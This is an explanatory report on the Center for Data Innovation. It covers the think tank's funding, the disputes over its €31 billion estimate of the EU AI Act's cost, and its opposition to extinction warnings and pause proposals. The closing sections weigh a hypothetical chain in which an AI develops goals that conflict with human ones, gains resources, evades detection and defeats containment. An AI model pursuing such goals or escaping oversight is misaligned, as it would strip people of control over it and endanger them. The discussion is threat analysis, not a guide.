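# The Center for Data Innovation and its critique of AI regulation

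## What is the Center for Data Innovation, and who pays for it?

The Center for Data Innovation is a think tank that studies and tries to influence public policy on data and artificial intelligence (AI). It is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit in Washington. Its analysts want governments to speed up the use of AI, and they oppose most laws that would restrict the technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. They have therefore opposed much of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties for AI systems according to risk, and they reject proposals to pause AI development. In the United States, they favor one light set of national rules over separate state laws.

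Several of the companies that those laws would bind give money to ITIF. Critics have used that fact against the Center for years.

### From open data to AI

ITIF founded the Center in July 2013, when people in technology policy talked more about "big data" than AI. ITIF (2013) announced that the Center would educate policymakers about the economic and social benefits of data. In one early project, analyst Travis Korte studied how data was changing communities and industries across the country. The announcement mentioned no risks, but the Center's current mission statement includes "challenges" as well as "opportunities".

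The Center started a European program in Brussels in November 2015, led by Paul MacDonnell. Robert D. Atkinson, ITIF's founder and its president at the time, said that Europe had an outsized influence on data policy around the world and needed "an impartial source of expert research and analysis" (ITIF, 2015). By January 2026, the Center's *About the Center* page listed London as a third location.

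The Center publishes reports and short commentaries, runs conferences, and answers government consultations. For example, the Center for Data Innovation (2025) sent the European Commission its views on a plan to spread AI through strategic industries. Castro and others also testify before the US Congress. The Center has published a free weekly newsletter from the start, and its regular round-up of data news is called "10 Bits". ITIF held the first Data Innovation Day, an annual set of talks, hackathons and data releases around a policy conference, on January 24, 2013, shortly before the Center was founded. More than 60 organizations took part.

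### Daniel Castro and the analysts

Daniel Castro founded the Center and has represented it publicly since. He studied foreign service at Georgetown University and information security at Carnegie Mellon, audited computer security at federal agencies for the Government Accountability Office, and joined ITIF in 2007. In 2015 the US commerce secretary appointed him to a council advising the department on data. On May 4, 2026, he succeeded Atkinson as president of ITIF.

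Castro most likely still directs the Center as well as serving as president, though ITIF's accounts are inconsistent. In its notice of the succession, ITIF described him as "having previously served as vice president and director" of the Center, which suggests he had given up both posts. But his November 2026 profile, ITIF's *Daniel Castro*, says that he founded the Center and "is director". ITIF revised that profile after the succession, since it puts the vice presidency in the past and the directorship in the present. ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* page from the same month names no new director and lists Castro first among the staff, though only as president. The notice was probably imprecise about which post had ended.

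The staff is small. Benjamin Mueller wrote the 2021 report that estimated the EU AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. Ayesha Bhatti, whom ITIF's *Data Innovation* page listed in May 2025 as head of digital policy for the UK and EU, spoke for the Center on British and European affairs. Hodan Omaar appeared in the Center for Data Innovation (2025) feed on the use of AI in science. David Kertai is a research assistant. Patrick Grady was a Center analyst on AI and content moderation, then led the technology practice at a Brussels public affairs consultancy. He returned in September 2026 as head of European tech at ITIF (2026), not at the Center. The two are often hard to tell apart because Castro writes for both and ITIF's website carries the Center's work.

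The most surprising recruit is Michelle Lopes Maldonado, who joined as associate director of AI policy on June 1, 2026. The Center argues against separate state AI laws, but she sponsored a state AI bill while serving three terms in Virginia's House of Delegates. According to *Michelle Lopes Maldonado*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, she got the bill through the legislature, and it would have required impact assessments to address algorithmic fairness. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025.

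### The money

The Center gets its funding through ITIF, whose 2026 *Our Supporters* page has 61 entries for donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and SpaceX, as well as drug makers, telephone and cable companies, Disney, Universal Music, nine trade associations and five foundations. One donor is anonymous, and OpenAI is not listed by name.

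The list does not include amounts, so a reader cannot tell a gift of $11,000 from one of $1 million. It also does not show whether any donor earmarked money for the Center's work.

Siviq's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* page, which reproduces data from US nonprofits' mandatory tax filings, shows that ITIF had income of $6.65 million in the year to February 2024. About 96 percent of that, $6.35 million, came from contributions and grants. Income had peaked at $8.25 million two years earlier, and it fell again to $5.80 million in the year to February 2025, when ITIF spent $1.12 million more than it took in. A deficit that size gives ITIF reason to keep its donors happy, although it also had $8.6 million in net assets to draw on.

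If all 61 donors had given exactly $10,000, they would have supplied $610,000, about a tenth of the contributions in the year to February 2024. The list is for a later year, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a good part of the money comes from much larger gifts. One donor, the Hewlett Foundation, does publish an amount. Its *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* page records $100,000 for general support over 24 months from November 2020, which was under one percent of ITIF's income in each year.

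None of these totals separates the Center from the rest of ITIF, which had 43 employees in the year to February 2024. The European operation is small, with ITIF reporting one office, four employees and $81,547 in spending there that year.

### Do the donors shape the conclusions?

The most specific criticism concerns disclosure. In 2020 Google's entry in the EU Transparency Register, the public database where lobbyists declare their interests, listed membership of the Center, but the Center's own entry did not mention Google. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020), published with the German watchdog LobbyControl, called this a clear violation of the register's code of conduct, and Corporate Europe Observatory filed complaints about both the Center and ITIF. It also alleged that technology firms and their lobby groups "seem to have been involved" in setting up, funding and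 overseeing the Center. These are campaigners' accusations, not a ruling. The mismatch between the entries is still a failing in an organization that had promised Brussels impartial research, though it does not show that Google changed that research.

A year later, The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) criticized ITIF's board. It responded to the Center's €31 billion estimate by listing eight board members who worked, or had worked, for technology and telecom companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Google. Most of them had jobs in government affairs or public policy. The article gave readers a reason to be suspicious of the estimate, but dismissed it as "fuzzy, cherry-picked math" without identifying an error. The board still had industry ties in the year to February 2024. Shannon Kellogg, on the 2021 list as Amazon's director of public policy, was still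 a member, and the treasurer was Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that is also among the donors. ITIF classed 26 of its 27 voting board members as independent, but on a US tax return that word concerns a member's pay from the nonprofit and dealings with it, not what the member's employer wants from Congress.

Other researchers have described a wider pattern. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates corporations, describes think tanks and associations that take technology companies' money and repeat their message until it seems to have broad support. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that "regulation stifles innovation" was one of the dominant arguments in 100 news stories from around four AI policy events. The Center makes this argument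 too, but counting how often it appears in the news cannot establish why any particular person makes it.

ITIF says that donors do not direct its work, and its staff ethics code lists "editorial independence" among its principles. Such independence is hard to verify from outside. But ITIF openly professes "a considered faith in markets and businesses of all sizes" and holds that innovation usually does best when companies, including large ones, compete under relatively few restrictions. An organization with those convictions would attract money from large companies even if no donor asked for anything. The donations may therefore fund more work promoting views ITIF already held. That would be a milder influence than dictating conclusions, but it still matters because a view with wealthy backers gets more reports, events and staff than one without them.

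In September 2026, Castro published a piece arguing that policymakers should make AI systems safer without slowing their development. The head of Anthropic, which is on ITIF's list of donors, had urged a slowdown. The piece is partial evidence that no single donor can control what ITIF publishes.

It is weaker evidence about the influence of industry as a whole. Anthropic's share of ITIF's income is unknown and may be small. NVIDIA is also a donor, and it would lose business in a slowdown because it sells the chips that AI developers train their models on. In November 2026, after an alleged Chinese espionage operation involving NVIDIA's former chief executive, Castro opposed sweeping new limits on chip exports because he said they could weaken American semiconductor companies and help Chinese ones. He preferred targeted enforcement, a position that may well be right and that also suits NVIDIA.

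A better test would be a position that hurts most of the technology donors at once, and ITIF has taken at least one. In 2011 it backed the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act, two US bills that Google and much of the internet industry fought. ITIF acknowledged that many of its supporters disagreed. The example is old, and it concerns copyright, where film and music companies want the opposite of what internet platforms want. Large technology companies disagree among themselves less often about AI regulation, so donor pressure and sincere conviction would usually lead the Center to the same conclusion. Publishing the amounts donors give, and any grants earmarked for the Center, would at least let outsiders look for a connection between the money and the subjects the Center covers. The Center has become somewhat more open about its events, and its notice for a January 2026 meeting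 in Washington named Google as the sponsor.

### Innovation first, or precaution first

The Center's arguments on AI mostly come from one premise, which readers can judge without knowing anything about the donors.

The precautionary principle holds that governments may restrict a new technology before anyone has proved harm, if the possible harm is serious. It came into wide use through environmental policy. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applied it to threats of "serious or irreversible damage", where a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective protection. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees "a strong precautionary and ethics-driven philosophy" in the EU's approach to AI. In practice, this means that developers have duties before any accident occurs. Under the EU AI Act, the maker of software that grades students must meet requirements on data, documentation and human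 oversight even if the software has never graded a student wrongly.

ITIF proposes an innovation principle in its place, which would allow new technologies by default and regulate harms once they appear. ITIF says public policy "should almost always err on the side of spurring innovation". *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 ITIF report by Castro and Michael McLaughlin, applies this principle to AI and argues that rules aimed at speculative harms hold back its development and use. The argument deserves serious consideration because regulators can easily miss the harm done when a rule keeps a good product off the market. The people it would have helped usually never find out, whereas an injury from a bad product has a victim and often leads to a lawsuit.

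The argument depends on being able to correct mistakes. Some harms can't be undone by the time they are proven, so waiting for proof means acting too late. To see why this matters, suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of bringing a net benefit worth 10 a year and a 10% chance of causing a net loss of 20 a year, and that a year of testing would reveal which it is.

If regulators can withdraw the system after a bad first year, releasing it now has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7 for that year. Waiting has a value of zero, so following the innovation principle is the better choice. Now suppose nobody can withdraw the system and the loss would last ten years. With the same odds and yearly harm, the expected loss rises from 2 to 20, the expected value of immediate release falls to 9 − 20 = −11, and a year of testing is the better choice. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made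 the general argument in a 1974 paper on irreversible environmental damage. They argued that when a decision cannot be reversed and better information is coming, keeping the choice open is valuable in itself.

Defenders of the innovation principle can fairly reply that delay can also be irreversible, since a patient may die while a useful diagnostic tool awaits approval. Testing may also miss a problem that only appears in ordinary use, in which case the year of waiting achieves nothing. ITIF also says "almost always", which leaves room for exceptions, so the disagreement is about which kinds of AI should be exceptions and who has to prove it.

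The Center's premise looks reasonable for much of what the EU AI Act covers. A school can regrade an exam, for example, although the correction may do little for a student who has already lost a university place. The premise is much harder to apply to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If such a model turns out to give real help to someone planning an attack, its developer cannot recall the copies.

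## Was the Center right about the cost of the EU AI Act?

The Center estimated in July 2021 that the EU AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years, about ten times what the underlying study supports. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the law three months earlier. The Center had a better case for two narrower claims, that compliance could be very expensive for a small company building its compliance process from scratch and that the draft law counted a lot of ordinary software as AI.

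### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. Systems that can affect people's safety or fundamental rights are classed as high-risk, and the Act's main requirements apply to them. In the 2021 proposal, as ITIF summarized it, these were systems used in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, border control and the courts. Lighter requirements apply to chatbots and some other systems, chiefly that people be told they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses face almost no requirements.

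The developer of a high-risk system has to meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, and check that the system complies before selling it. The developer also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The cost of the law therefore depends heavily on how many AI systems count as high-risk.

### Where the €31 billion came from

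*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for Mueller's report, predicted that complying with the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. It also predicted that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20 percent.

Mueller took his numbers from a study that the Commission had ordered. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would add €29,277, or about 17 percent, to the cost of a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They then scaled that up using forecasts of AI investment. If every AI system in the EU had to comply, and no company was already doing any of the required work, their yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion, almost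 the same as Mueller's total.

Renda and colleagues assumed instead that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk and that companies already did some of the required work. With both changes, the cost over the same five years is €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion including conformity assessment, the formal check before a product goes on sale.

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, objected publicly in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It said the Center had wrongly applied the 17 percent to all AI investment and had ignored what companies do anyway. A Commission official told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, the same thing.

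The arithmetic supports them. Dividing €31 billion by 17 percent gives about €182 billion, which matches the study's higher forecast of total EU investment in AI for 2021 to 2025. In effect, the Center estimated the cost of the law as if it classified every AI system as high-risk.

The illustrative calculations below change only the high-risk share and keep the 17 percent and the €182 billion. They don't deduct anything for work that companies already do.

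| High-risk share of AI investment | Where the share comes from | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Implied by the Center's total | €31 billion |
| 35% | Mueller's reply to his critics | €10.9 billion |
| 15% | Top of the Commission's range | €4.7 billion |
| 10% | Assumption of Renda and colleagues | €3.1 billion |
| 5% | Bottom of the Commission's range | €1.6 billion |

Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent figure was arbitrary and that up to 35 percent of the European economy was exposed. He added that regulators could lengthen the high-risk list later. He was right that nobody knew the true share, which Renda and colleagues had themselves called "unknown." In *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), a news story that ITIF reposted, Mueller said the whole debate depended on that fraction.

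But his own 35 percent figure reduces the five-year cost to €10.9 billion, the amount he had predicted for 2025 alone. The figure is also a poor measure of what the Act covers, because it counts entire sectors such as health and education. CEPS pointed out that in education the proposal covered only systems that assess students or determine admissions. It would not cover a program that plans a school's timetable, for example.

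Mueller had a stronger answer about the work that companies do anyway. He asked why the law was needed if businesses already make their systems accurate and robust. The Commission replied that it could not leave people's rights and safety to companies' good will. A law can change what careless companies do while costing careful ones little, so Mueller's question does not justify his total.

The size of the deduction is still open to doubt. Renda and colleagues had no survey of how ready companies were, so they inferred it from how heavily each sector used data. They also assumed companies would learn quickly, so their estimated saving grew from about 9 percent at the start to 36 percent in 2025.

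The total was high for two other reasons. It includes €2.7 billion for 2021, when the Act was only a proposal, and it uses the higher of two market forecasts. Renda and colleagues thought the higher forecast was more accurate, but the lower one gives only €13.6 billion, even with every system counted as high-risk.

The predicted fall in investment has a similar weakness. If 10 percent of AI investment went to high-risk systems and the Act eliminated all of it, total investment would fall by 10 percent, about half of what the Center predicted. The fall would be larger only if the law also deterred investment in systems that it hardly regulates. If the high-risk share were 35 percent, more than half of that investment would have to disappear to match the prediction.

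Compliance is only part of a law's cost. The Center left out slower adoption of AI and the loss of entrepreneurs to other countries, saying it could not quantify them. Renda and colleagues did not estimate the cost of delays while products await certification. The full cost could therefore be well above €4.4 billion. The Commission expected gains from public trust and legal certainty, but Mueller answered that there was no evidence of a "trust gap" holding back European AI. Neither side quantified these effects in their exchange.

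### Would a small company pay €400,000?

The Center's figure for small companies is better supported. Mueller wrote that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40 percent of its profits. CEPS suspected that he had added two numbers from the study: €330,050, the maximum cost of setting up a quality management system and getting one product through its assessment, and €71,400 for a year's upkeep.

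Mueller was justified in adding the costs, and Renda and colleagues gave the same sum, €401,450, as the top of their range for a company's first year. But their sum was for a company with 100 employees and no existing quality system, while Mueller applied it to businesses with up to 50. For a company of 50, the study's range is €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if the company only has to upgrade an existing system. Mueller's figure was therefore about a quarter above the highest estimate for a company of that size. Most of the cost is also one-time. His estimate that it would take 40 percent of profit implies a profit of €1 million, and yearly upkeep would take about 7 percent of that.

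A Commission official called the €400,000 case "truly exceptional" because most of the companies affected already had quality systems under product safety law. Mueller replied that this would favor established companies over new ones. That was his best argument, and the study supports it. Renda and colleagues warned that the setup cost might deter newcomers while mattering less to companies already in the market.

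In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticized the Center for confusing the study by Renda and colleagues with the Commission's impact assessment, which drew on the study but left out some of its costs. CEPS noticed the same mistake because the Center had cited page numbers that the impact assessment doesn't have.

The Center could have argued that, for a new company with no quality system, the Commission's estimate was much further from the study's range than Mueller's €400,000 was, but the confusion hid this point. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's official assessment put the maximum cost for a company at €10,000. Commission staff had left quality systems out of the assessment because they thought including them would be "misleading" when most companies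 already had one. In 2025 the Commission conceded that several of its cost estimates might have been too low.

### Newer figures

Nobody has yet measured what the high-risk duties cost, because they have not begun, so the recent figures are mostly forecasts, as the Center's was. The 2024 Act set the duties to start in August 2026, and lawmakers have since postponed them. No company had to meet them during the five years the Center's estimate covered, 2021 to 2025, though some spent money preparing early. The delay does not make the estimate a failed forecast, since Mueller was pricing a proposal that many people expected to take effect sooner.

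*The Executive Brief* (2025) by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for Europe's digital industries, mistakenly puts the cost of the Act at €3.3 billion a year on the assumption that it covers 10 percent of AI products. The brief cites the 2021 study, but in that study €3.3 billion is the global cost in 2025, and the figure for the EU is €726 million.

The estimates for small companies have risen. In a March letter, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) used figures of €319,000 and €600,000. The lower figure comes from the 2021 study. The higher figure, from a 2025 report for the German AI Association, includes compliance staff, outside certification, and 10 to 20 percent of managers' time. An industry association has an interest in a high number, but these are real expenses that the 2021 study did not fully count.

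Some of the Act's costs won't appear in compliance budgets. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) describes a manufacturer whose production lines kept shutting down at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, looked at what the Act would require, and dropped the project. Bonefeld-Dahl runs DIGITALEUROPE, and one unnamed company is little evidence of how common such decisions are. But a company that drops a project spends almost nothing on compliance, so estimates like those of 2021 would miss the loss.

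The Commission's recent figures also suggest that duties other than the high-risk ones impose significant costs. It estimated that postponing the high-risk duties would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs. It also estimated that removing a duty to make sure staff understand AI, which applied to companies whether or not their systems were high-risk, would save €223 million.

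### The rest of the European campaign

In December 2021, the Center's *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) argued that the draft Act's definition of AI covered most software. The definition listed techniques that would bring a program under the law, including logic-based and statistical methods. The paper's best example was a school that uses an Excel macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. Because the macro helps decide admissions, the school would be using a high-risk AI system.

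The Center also used the broad definition of AI to defend its €31 billion estimate. This defense has some merit, because forecasts of AI investment don't include Excel macros. That is a reason to recalculate the cost, but it doesn't justify treating every AI system as high-risk.

The Center was right about the definition itself. The final Act dropped the list of techniques and defines AI by a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so the school's macro would most likely not be covered. The Center deserves little credit for the change, since lawmakers drew on a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

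The Center's complaint about European data law predates the Act. In a 2018 report, Nick Wallace and Castro argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, would hold back AI by restricting the reuse of data and by giving people a right to human review of some automated decisions. Companies report conflicts of this kind. DIGITALEUROPE cites a consultancy that abandoned a tool it had built for screening job applicants. The AI Act required the consultancy to test the tool for bias, which meant using data on ethnicity, but the GDPR required each applicant's explicit consent.

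The Center's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* reports, from 2019 and 2021, compared the United States, China and the EU on talent, research, development, adoption, data and hardware. In 2021 the United States scored 44.6 points out of 100, China 32 and the EU 23.3. The EU's weak position gave the Center a reason to oppose new burdens, but the rankings can't show the AI Act's effects because the Center published both before the Commission proposed the law.

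The Center prefers the approach Britain chose in a 2023 white paper, which left AI to existing regulators working from shared principles. Barczentewicz and Mueller had similarly argued that if unfair hiring is the problem, governments should police hiring, whether or not an employer uses AI. That would spare harmless software, but it depends on whether an existing regulator can spot discrimination in a system it may not understand. The Act requires documentation partly for that reason.

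The EU also considered an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Compensating people after they are harmed is closer to the Center's innovation principle than imposing duties in advance, as the AI Act does, though fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from launching a product.

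### Why did the EU delay the Act?

After the Act became law, the Center backed calls to pause or simplify it, and the EU soon did some of both. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and toys start on August 2, 2028.

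Writing for the Center in *Until Europe Admits Its Regulatory Mistakes*, Bhatti welcomed the proposed delay but said that it would "kick the can down the road" while the EU still put precaution ahead of progress. She also complained that large companies still bore the heaviest burdens, whereas in 2021 the Center had emphasized the costs to small ones.

The final law confirmed her fears in part. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, found that the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach remained intact, although companies gained more room to use sensitive data to detect bias. This eases the GDPR conflict that stopped the hiring tool. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, came close to the Center's view, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real". Civil rights groups saw the changes as a serious loss. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* warned that people would wait more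 than a year longer for protection, and that companies might rush noncompliant systems onto the market before the new deadline.

There is little evidence that the Center caused the delay, which has simpler explanations. The Act relied on technical standards to specify how companies should comply, and those standards were late. Many governments had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce it. *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Euronews, 2025) reports that the Commission gave much the same explanation and added that companies needed time to adapt. These problems lend some support to the Center's claim that the EU regulated too early, but they would have forced a decision about the deadline even without the Center.

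Political pressure also came from much more powerful people. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) introduces the omnibus by citing Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, a report by Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, and repeated demands from the EU's national leaders for simpler rules. Business groups pushed in the same direction. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed deadlines of December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The EU adopted those dates, although the Commission had already proposed them as the latest possible ones. Niestadt's overview of the debate covers industry groups, campaigners and two think tanks, but not the Center, though she notes that her list is not exhaustive.

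The Center's clearest contribution was its €31 billion estimate. Bonefeld-Dahl's article for *The Parliament Magazine* put that figure in its headline on March 13, 2026, five days before the two responsible committees of the European Parliament voted on a delay. The article also repeated the 20 percent fall in investment and the 40 percent figure for profits. These numbers almost certainly came from Mueller's report, though the article does not mention the Center. A discredited estimate was therefore still being used to argue for delay nearly five years after the report. It probably did not decide the outcome, since national governments agreed their own position in favor of a delay the day the article came out, and the committees backed one by 101 votes to 9.

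## Why does the Center reject extinction warnings and calls for a pause?

The Center objected to the EU AI Act mainly because of what it would cost. It opposes a pause in AI development mainly because its analysts see no evidence that AI is likely to wipe out humanity and think delay would give up real benefits to prevent a speculative harm. Their argument is strong against a permanent ban and against treating guesses as measurements. It is weaker against a modest slowdown, and events in 2026 have undermined some of the claims behind it.

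### From the Luddite Award to the Senate

In January 2016, ITIF (2016) gave its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for the year's worst opposition to technology, to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. They won 27 percent of a public vote among ten nominees, including campaigners for a ban on "killer robots". Atkinson singled out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He said that neither was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research. But he objected that talk of doom would reduce public support for the whole field. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a post on a computing society's blog, called the prize "dumb" and objected that not all innovation is good.

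Atkinson made the full argument that June in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths* (2016). He listed human extinction as the last of five myths about AI and wrote that we would be "lucky if smart machines become smart enough to make us a sandwich". He reasoned that computer chips were improving more slowly and that AI had made little progress outside deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. He also thought that people would stay in control of any machines as intelligent as themselves, because they "would never build them unless they are largely safe".

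Deep learning alone was enough to prove the forecast wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's head, Amodei, wrote that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now produced most of the leading AI developers' code. Atkinson's point about control assumed that companies racing one another would hold back a system until they knew it was safe, which his opponents doubted. But he also asked governments to fund AI safety research, which the Center still supports.

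In March 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Castro replied in *The Sky Is Not Falling* that "Skynet is not on the horizon", referring to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He said the risk for most people was that AI would arrive too late to improve their health care or prevent accidents. He also said a pause would give China an advantage.

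Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. David Moschella, a non-resident fellow at ITIF, responded in ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023). He thought climate change was a better comparison, since AI's risks would build up gradually and leave time to respond. He predicted that machine intelligence that surpasses humans "won't happen for a very long time, if ever".

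The Center's statement to a US Senate forum on doomsday scenarios that December was more careful. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) described three routes to catastrophe: an accident, deliberate misuse, and wider disruption, for example if AI helped one country assess another's ability to retaliate and so made nuclear war more likely. She objected to phrases like "God-like AI" because she thought they replaced evidence with religious imagery. But she conceded that policymakers cannot know which experts are right.

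Omaar proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would develop tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and plan what to do if someone built it. The proposal treated AGI as a real possibility, but companies would have taken part voluntarily, and nobody would have had to wait for the institute's findings before building a more capable system.

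At the same forum, Bourgon said that coming general AI systems were different from earlier technologies, so the approach of the last fifty years would not work (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, 2023). The Center had rejected that claim seven months earlier, in its most ambitious attempt to explain why people fear AI.

### The tech panic cycle

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) argued that fears about new technologies rise and fall in four stages. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know the technology and most are relaxed about it. "Rising Panic" follows when critics, threatened industries, journalists and politicians repeat one another's fears. In "Deflating Fears", the public uses the product and finds it helpful. In "Moving On", the critics shift their worries to something newer.

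Their examples were printed books, recorded sound and film. After the phonograph reached the public, musicians feared for their jobs and newspapers blamed jazz for murder. In 1927 a Heidelberg physician connected the "jazz age" with tooth decay. The American musicians' union banned its members from recording in 1942, but listeners already liked records, and in one poll 73 percent of Americans wanted legal action against the union. Live music survived alongside records. Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text, images and music, in the second stage, and told policymakers to "hit pause" on new rules for it until the fourth.

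This history is a good reason not to treat a fear's popularity as evidence for it, but it doesn't help much in identifying which fears are false, because Grady and Castro chose cases whose endings they already knew. Public health experts warned about leaded gasoline in the 1920s, and the United States did not fully ban it for ordinary cars until 1996. A policymaker in 1925 who followed the cycle could have dismissed those warnings as the second stage of a panic. The advice to wait for the fourth stage has the same defect, since a correct fear may never fade, or may fade only after people have fixed the problem.

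Even the Center's own examples include problems that people acted to fix. The musicians' union lifted its ban in return for royalties, so the worried musicians helped shape the outcome that later made them look foolish. Grady and Castro acknowledged that society "often adapted to mitigate risks" but did not explain how it would adapt if policymakers ignored the warnings.

They also questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. Musk started a competing AI company within a month of signing the pause letter, and a nonprofit set up by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, received nearly $15 million in grants. It is fair to ask about these incentives, as it is about ITIF's donors. But in the earlier panics the loudest critics were often people whom the technology threatened, such as monks who copied books by hand, whereas many of those now warning about AI build it for a living. Executives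 might still gain from sounding alarmed if it makes their product seem powerful or leads to rules that burden smaller rivals, but that explanation fits poorly when the person warning is an employee who resigns.

### Does the 10 percent figure mean anything?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people.

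Castro replied eight days later in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He first argued that the number had no empirical basis. No AI system has ever tried to exterminate humanity, so there is no historical rate to use, and no model converts today's capabilities into a probability of extinction.

He is right that nobody measured the 10 percent. But a probability can also express a judgment about an event that has never happened, as when an engineer estimates the chance that a new rocket will fail on its first flight. Such judgments are more reliable when the people making them have a record of being right, and nobody has such a record on extinction. *The Economist* once asked 15 AI experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events such as elections, to estimate the risk. Built In's *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?*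 reports that the experts' estimates were almost ten times as high as the forecasters', and that the experts did not change their minds after seeing the forecasters' answers. Hubinger's figure is therefore evidence of what one well-informed person believes, and other informed people give very different estimates.

Castro's argument also depends on an estimate of the risk. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent and a year's slowdown would reduce it by a tenth, the slowdown would save about 8 million of the 8.2 billion people alive, on average. If the same delay held up medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths that year, 6 million more people would die, so the benefit and harm would nearly balance. But if the risk is 10 percent, the slowdown would save about 82 million lives, far more than the delay would lose. These inputs are invented, and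 they leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent. Still, the comparison shows that Castro's warning about lost benefits works only if the risk is low or slowing down would hardly reduce it, and missing data cannot establish either.

Castro also argues that extinction would require a chain of events. An AI system would have to become vastly more capable, develop goals that conflict with ours, and gain enough autonomy and resources. People would have to fail to detect or contain it. Finally, the system would have to overcome any remaining technical and physical obstacles.

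If each of those five steps had an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of all five happening would be about 3 percent. To reach Hubinger's 10 percent, the steps would need to average about 63 percent each. But the steps are not independent, because a vastly more capable system would also be better at acquiring resources and avoiding detection. If the first step had a 50 percent chance, and each later step had an 80 percent chance if the steps before it had happened, the total would be about 20 percent.

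Companies are trying to bring about some of the steps, since they want more capable systems and sell autonomy as a feature. The uncertainty is mostly about whether an AI system would develop dangerous goals and whether it could then defeat everyone who tried to stop it. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers the second doubt with a chess analogy. A person who plays a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. The analogy helps only if the AI is already working against us, so it does not address whether an AI would develop dangerous goals. But Castro's chain describes only one route to disaster, and Omaar's statement had included another, misuse, in which a human supplies the dangerous goal.

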